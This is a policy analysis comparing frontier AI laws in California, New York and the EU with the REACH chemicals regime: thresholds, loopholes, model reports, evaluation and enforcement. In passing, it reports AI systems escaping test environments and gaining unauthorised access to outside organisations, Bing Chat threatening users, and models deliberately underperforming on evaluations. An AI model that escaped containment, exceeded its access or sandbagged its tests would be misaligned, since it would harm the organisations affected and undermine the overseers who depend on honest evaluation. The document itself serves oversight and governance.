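SB 53 leaves finer distinctions between models to their developers. A large developer's safety framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and it may set several tiers. This lets the developer base its precautions on what a model can do rather than how large the model is. But a developer under SB 53 largely decides for itself when it needs more evidence, whereas REACH's legislators fixed the tonnage bands and the studies required at each.

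### Why a compute line goes out of date

A solvent is as toxic today as it was in 2007, so REACH has had no technical reason to move its tonnage bands. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so regulators would have to lower a compute threshold over time to keep covering it.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, and a developer today needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that can help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack.

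| Years from now | Compute needed for the same capability | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above the line | Above the line |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 2 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 4 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

After three years, a developer needs one eighth of the original compute. A tonnage band would go out of date as fast only if a kilogram of solvent became eight times as toxic in that time. This result depends heavily on the assumed halving time of one year. With a halving time of eight months, the model would need only 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, already below the EU's threshold. With a halving time of two years, it would need 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

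A fixed threshold also goes out of date in the opposite direction, by covering more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a model at the frontier today will have used 1/64 as much compute as the leading models three years from now. A model trained at the threshold then would be more capable than one trained at it today, because of better algorithms, but it would be far behind the frontier.

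Lawmakers would have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve if they want to catch every model that could help with a cyberattack, but raise it if they want to cover only the leading developers. The existing laws lean towards covering the leading developers. The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's yearly review is meant to keep the definition on models "at the frontier". According to SB 53's findings, however, models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and further legislation may be needed then.

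The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes a similar approach. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that a Commerce Department official could raise the compute threshold by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower it.

Lawmakers also disagree about who should update the thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the advantages of setting a basic threshold in statute and letting an agency update the technical details. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its figure when changes in technology make that necessary. In California, the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents, according to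 a California State Assembly analysis.

### Staying below the line

Ten firms that each make 9 tonnes of a dye must submit far less data under REACH than one firm that makes 90. SB 53 seems to allow something similar. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to a second, which trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company used more than 10²⁶ by itself, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. A court might reject this arrangement if the companies had no other reason for it. It would also be less attractive than splitting chemical volumes, because the first company would have to hand over a much more valuable asset.

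Distillation is an easier way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer uses the outputs of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. If the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 5 × 10²⁴, the small one is below every threshold in the table of laws above. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act as first signed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The 2026 amendment dropped that clause. Developers also distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, so a regulator cannot treat distillation as a sign of evasion. The gap in coverage is widest when a different company collects the outputs, since it may never have trained a frontier model and may have no obligations under these laws.

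The EU's rules on fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further, also have a gap. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2 × 10²⁵, twice the amount at which the law presumes systemic risk in a new model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, so a company may face a stricter limit when it knows less. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and it says it will assess each case individually.

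Training compute thresholds also leave out the compute used to run the model. Suppose a model finds a way into a particular computer system in 1% of its attempts. If an attacker runs it 300 times and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 95%, with no change in training compute. REACH partly addresses the equivalent problem by requiring registrants to update their dossiers when they learn of a new use. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but running an unchanged model for longer would not normally count as a modification.

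### Thresholds for companies

Some lawmakers prefer thresholds based on the developer's finances. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total and more than $5 million on at least one model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill would drop the compute threshold and use spending alone, covering any company that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. The Reason Foundation warns that companies will struggle to comply if each state adopts its own definition.

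A revenue test exempts small firms, but it can also exempt well-funded firms with little revenue. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing could train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under SB 53, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it would not have to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk.

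The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would address this with three tiers. Anyone who trains a model past 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on it and disclose incidents, whatever their revenue. A "large" developer would also need annual independent audits. PolicyRisk describes this tier as developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, gives $5 billion and $10 billion as the figures for the top tier and estimates that roughly five companies would qualify. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* explains that auditors would check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, while licensed reviewers would judge whether a top-tier developer's practices are good enough.

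The bill comes closer than any enacted law to the graduated demands of REACH. But its requirements rise with a company's wealth, which indicates how much testing the company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. A small firm that distils a capable model would still face few or no requirements. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan released a revised version of the bill in November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make.

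### Thresholds for capabilities

The alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor commissioned before SB 53 became law, argues that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. In the firm's example, a small model that helps people design malware would face scrutiny, while a large one that only analyses business data might not. The report proposes tiered duties based on a model's capabilities, who can access it, where people use it and how it performs when testers attack it.

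Setting tiers by capability would measure danger more directly, but a regulator would need test results to assign a model to a tier, and the tier is meant to determine which test results the developer must provide. Developers could also dispute the results, or might not know their tier until they had finished training. REACH has the same difficulty at low tonnages, where predictions are used to determine which existing substances need toxicity tests.

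The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It presumes from a model's training compute that the model has the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the developer can try to rebut this by showing that it lacks them. The developer's duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument, so a delayed decision burdens the developer. Under REACH, by contrast, a company that claims it does not need a study can leave the study out until ECHA finds fault with the claim.

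The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This could catch a capable distilled model that the threshold misses. But a developer below the threshold does not have to run the evaluations that would reveal the danger, so the evidence has to come from someone else. Testing an AI model costs outsiders much less than testing a solvent, but they can usually do it only after the model's release.

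## Capability evidence from AI developers before release

The EU and California require companies that develop the most advanced AI models to report whether those models could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon. New York will require such reports from January 2027. None of the three makes a developer get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The developer judges its own evidence, much as a chemical company does when it registers a substance under REACH.

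### What developers must publish and submit

A law can make a developer publish its evidence, submit it to an authority, or wait for the authority's consent. The EU mainly requires submission, while the American states mainly require publication.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | A summary of the report on the model, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | A report on each new frontier model; large developers add a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | The same |
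| Submit | The full report on the model, to the Commission's AI Office | Large developers: summaries of risks from their internal use of models, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Wait for consent | No | No | No, but a large developer needs a current disclosure statement |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

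The New York entries follow a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The information on EU fines comes from another law firm, WSGR.

In California, a developer must publish its report before or when it deploys the model, according to the text in AGORA. It can use its system card, the long document that many developers already publish with a new model, as the report. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

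SB 53 does not require any official to check whether the risk assessments in these reports were competent, although the Office of Emergency Services must review reports of safety incidents and the Attorney General can sue. A developer that ran a weak test and summarised it honestly has complied, unless its own framework promised a better one. Because breaking that framework is a violation, a cautious company has a reason to promise less in it.

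SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a laboratory below the revenue threshold faces no fine under that law if it fails to publish even the basic facts about its model.

Before passing SB 53, California legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York requires the same frameworks and model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster, but its new office can add reporting duties by regulation. SB 53 has no comparable provision. Illinois's law also centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, AEI notes.

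### The EU's Model Report

The EU asks for much more detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Other developers must show compliance another way.

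A signatory must assess four risks for every model that the Act treats as posing systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It then writes a Model Report containing:

- what the model can do, how the company trained it and how people are likely to use it;
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and under what conditions that reasoning would fail;
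- all relevant test results, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- the safeguards against misuse and theft, and the limits of the safeguards against misuse;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

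The random samples give the AI Office some of the raw evidence, which ECHA usually lacks. They help to reveal tests that went wrong, for instance because the model refused to answer and so appeared less capable than it was, but five samples may be too few. Five random samples would include at least one spoiled run 67% of the time if refusals spoiled 20% of the runs, but only 23% of the time if they spoiled 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 50 would raise that 23% to 92%.

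The AI Office may receive all this after the release. A signatory normally has to provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market, but it can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory sends an interim report, which must justify the release but need not include the test results.

Suppose a developer releases a model for anyone to download on Monday 1 March 2027 and uses the full extension. The AI Office gets the test results on 22 March, when people will have been copying the model for three weeks. REACH has a similar weakness, because a company can register a high-volume chemical with only a plan for the longer studies. But the AI developer should already have its results, since the Code requires it to finish the assessment before release.

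The developer also decides what the results mean. It sets its own risk tiers, decides which risks it will accept, and may release the model once it judges the model's risks acceptable. The AI Office should see this general method before release, because the developer must settle its framework at least two weeks beforehand and hand it over within five business days of doing so.

Signatories must update the report on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines their reasoning. A large increase in the computing power used to run the model could trigger an early update.

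### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, test a model itself, demand safeguards, impose fines, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first choice, with formal powers for cases the dialogues do not resolve.

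The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Public attention soon moved to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

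The AI Act may not cover such cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute this. The Code covers development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act is somewhat unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

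California has gone further. Its Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also objects to deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

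Most of this activity followed incidents. Apart from the August requests, there is little sign that a regulator acted because it read a report and found the evidence weak. Coverage up to early December 2026 describes requests for information and a lawsuit, but no fine or withdrawal under the AI Act.

### How good the reports are

Much less evidence exists about the quality of AI developers' reports than about that of REACH dossiers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 safety and security commitments in a draft of the Code with leading AI companies' public documents, collecting relevant passages for individual measures. The comparison helps readers judge whether the Code requires anything unusual. But a company's statement that it tests for cyber risks does not show that the tests were good, just as a completed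 field in a REACH dossier does not show that a study was sound.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a more specific complaint in September 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is correct, OpenAI may have breached SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A single allegation against one company does not show how common such omissions are.

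Casper and colleagues explain why the evidence companies publish may be a poor guide to the evidence they don't. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, they write, never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. A company gains little from publishing an embarrassing result, so the public record probably overrepresents reassuring ones.

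Germany's BfR audited 1,814 chemical dossiers, but a similar audit would be hard to carry out for AI. Outsiders cannot read the full Model Reports, and they would have no fixed list to check them against. REACH's annexes name the required studies, while the Code calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations and lets developers choose the tests.

### Independent tests and failed tests

Independent testing can show whether a developer's own rating is plausible. The Code requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions. These evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, and the developer must give them enough time, computing power and information to do the work.

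Where appropriate, the evaluators also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In REACH's terms, tests on that version are evidence of hazard more than of risk, because they show more about what the model can do with minimal safeguards than about what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

A model that breaks into a simulated company network has shown that it can do so, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it might have succeeded with better tools, more time or different instructions.

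Testing a model too few times can also give regulators the wrong impression, even if the developer reports the result truthfully. If a model can break into a particular network in 5% of its attempts, a developer that runs the test ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal can keep trying until an attempt works.

The Code tries to deal with this by requiring signatories to work at least as hard as likely attackers would to draw out a model's abilities, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. But the developer chooses the outside evaluators, and nobody can be sure how inventive a future attacker will be.

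Toxicologists have a similar problem, since a rat study can miss an effect that appears only in people. But they have standard protocols, so two laboratories can run the same study and compare results. AI evaluators have not agreed on such protocols. If one developer reports success in 10% of cyber tests and another in 30%, the second model may be more dangerous, or its developer may have tested it better. A rule that penalized high scores would therefore give developers a reason to test badly.

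### Would a check on form help?

REACH's entry check let weak evidence through because it covered only the form of submissions. A similar check might be useless for AI, since a neatly completed report can still describe a poor test.

After ECHA staff began reading doubtful entries in 2016, they sent back about a quarter of the dossiers they read, and companies fixed nearly all of these. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI also alleges that a part was missing. If the complaint is right, an official with a checklist could have noticed the gap before release without knowing anything about AI.

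None of the three AI laws includes such a check. In California and New York, the public checks after the developer has published, and a watchdog group can do this much faster than ECHA. But a watchdog group cannot hold back a release, demand a missing assessment, or see the confidential parts.

A formal check would still not detect that a cyber test gave the model too little time. It might also make weak evidence look official, because customers could mistake a certificate of completeness for a finding of safety. An AI regulator could reduce that risk by stating, as ECHA does in its decision letters, that it has not assessed the quality of the data.

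### Exceptions that developers grant themselves

Under REACH, companies use adaptations more often than standard studies. In a similar way, the Code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one for a particular risk. The developer then does not have to arrange outside testing for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it. If the claim covers every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary.

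The developer itself judges whether the new model meets three conditions. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. It gives its reasons in the Model Report but does not need permission.

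The earlier model may never have had a full assessment. Any model on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In contrast, a chemical company that uses read-across has to cite a study of the other substance.

Still, this exception is narrower than the ones in REACH in one important way. Chemical companies rely on adaptations most at the highest tonnages, where the legal requirements are greatest. The benchmark condition prevents an AI developer from using the Code's exception for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors. The exception is mostly useful for smaller and cheaper versions, which often don't need another round of outside tests.

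The allowance for minor increases could weaken that protection. Suppose model B scores one point higher than model A, and the developer treats the two as similarly safe. It then compares C with B, D with C, and so on, and each model scores one point higher than the last. The fifth model after A scores five points higher than A, although no outsider has tested any of the five. The Code does not clearly rule this out, but the AI Office would see each justification and could object.

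Another exception does apply to the most capable models. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations can test for biological weapons risks, so use of this exception could become common even if developers act in good faith. The AI Office could help prevent that by keeping a list of evaluators and publishing how often developers use each exception, as ECHA does for adaptations.

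### Review after release

ECHA checks a minority of registrations, usually years after the company has started selling. It has little choice, because about 68,000 registrations are open to compliance checks. An AI regulator has far fewer reports to read, which is the best reason to doubt that its checks must come as late.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Suppose ten companies each release four models and file two updates a year, making 60 reports. If a report takes as long to examine as a compliance check on a chemical, one employee can examine five a year, and 12 people could examine all 60. At the same rate, ECHA would need about 3,300 person-years to check each of its 16,500 substances once.

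Those experts also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's compute threshold within a few years. If the regulator received 300 reports a year, it would need 60 people to read them, and more if they reran some of the tests. The experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as an example of how to attract good people, by recruiting quickly and paying more than governments usually do, although it has no regulation to enforce. The AI Office can also draw on 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

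Reading every report would not remove the gap if the reports arrive on the day of release. At the pace assumed above, a team of five would need about two weeks to finish one report, and the model would be on sale during that time. With the 15-day extension, the wait would be about five weeks.

That is short by ECHA's standards but long compared with the time an AI model stays in use. A chemical may stay on the market for decades, so a correction after five years still protects people for a long time. But a developer may replace a model within a year. A regulator as slow as ECHA would be ordering better tests of a model that few people still used, after several successors had been released on the same kind of evidence.

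The main practical reason for letting chemicals onto the market before the long studies are finished is that animal studies can take two or three years. That reason is also weaker for AI because, according to the Code, 20 business days are enough for most evaluations of systemic risk. A regulator that wanted to read the results before release would delay a model by weeks, although that could be expensive for a company whose competitors did not face the same rule.

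### Fines, recalls and released weights

Companies obey most of ECHA's orders on time even though ECHA cannot cancel their registrations for ignoring one. This suggests that not every duty needs a power of withdrawal behind it. Large AI developers may have other reasons to comply, because they deal with the same regulators repeatedly and their business customers may ask about missing assessments.

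But the money at stake is different. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 million a day from a new model and needs another four weeks to test it properly. Waiting would cost it up to $280 million in sales, while California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Even for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, that is less than a day's revenue. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover is harder to ignore because it equals about 11 days of revenue.

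The EU can also remove a model from the market. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Whether it would do so is uncertain. If thousands of European firms had built products on a model, withdrawing it over a weak report would hurt them even though they had done nothing wrong. Smaller steps would be easier to use, such as stopping the model from running code until the developer has repeated a cyber test.

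A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and remove its safeguards. A chemical company that loses its registration may still sell what it has already made, but customers eventually use up that stock, while a model can be copied indefinitely. Evidence that arrives after the weights are published can warn people and help them prepare defences, but it is too late to support a decision to withhold the model.

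This is a good reason to demand more before a developer publishes weights than before it offers a model through its own servers, where it can still add safeguards or cut off access. Under the Code, which safeguards are suitable depends partly on the release method, but the developer can provide the report on the same schedule either way.

### Should developers have to prove safety first?

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* go beyond reporting and call for developers to demonstrate safety. A 2020 blog post applied REACH's "no data, no market" rule to AI. Casper and colleagues take a more modest position. They distinguish rules on what companies may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules on how they do it, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that governments should start with rules that produce evidence, because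 waiting for evidence before making any rules leaves companies in control of what the public learns. REACH registration is like the nutrition facts requirement, while authorisation is closer to the ban.

They also quote several opponents of stricter rules. California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed that bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI because there is no past data to calibrate them. Bommasani and colleagues, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), accept that policy can address uncertain risks but want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt measures that are hard to reverse.

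Casper and colleagues reply that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also point out that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The undisclosed affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

The opponents are right that today's tests cannot prove that an AI model has no dangerous abilities. A law that demanded such proof would either stop all releases or, more probably, lead officials to accept a standard set of documents as proof. REACH registration shows how easily officials can come to do this.

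Their objection is much weaker against a duty to run specified tests and let a regulator read the results before release, because such a duty does not depend on a forecast of catastrophe. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organisations, which weakens the claim that the dangers are hypothetical, at least for cyberattacks. Those events provide no comparable evidence about biological weapons.

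Once tests have shown that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, another test of the same ability would add little. A regulator would then need to know whether the safeguards hold when skilled people try to defeat them, how well the company protects the weights from theft, and who gets access. Those answers can be tested, but they can change after release when someone finds a new way around a safeguard.
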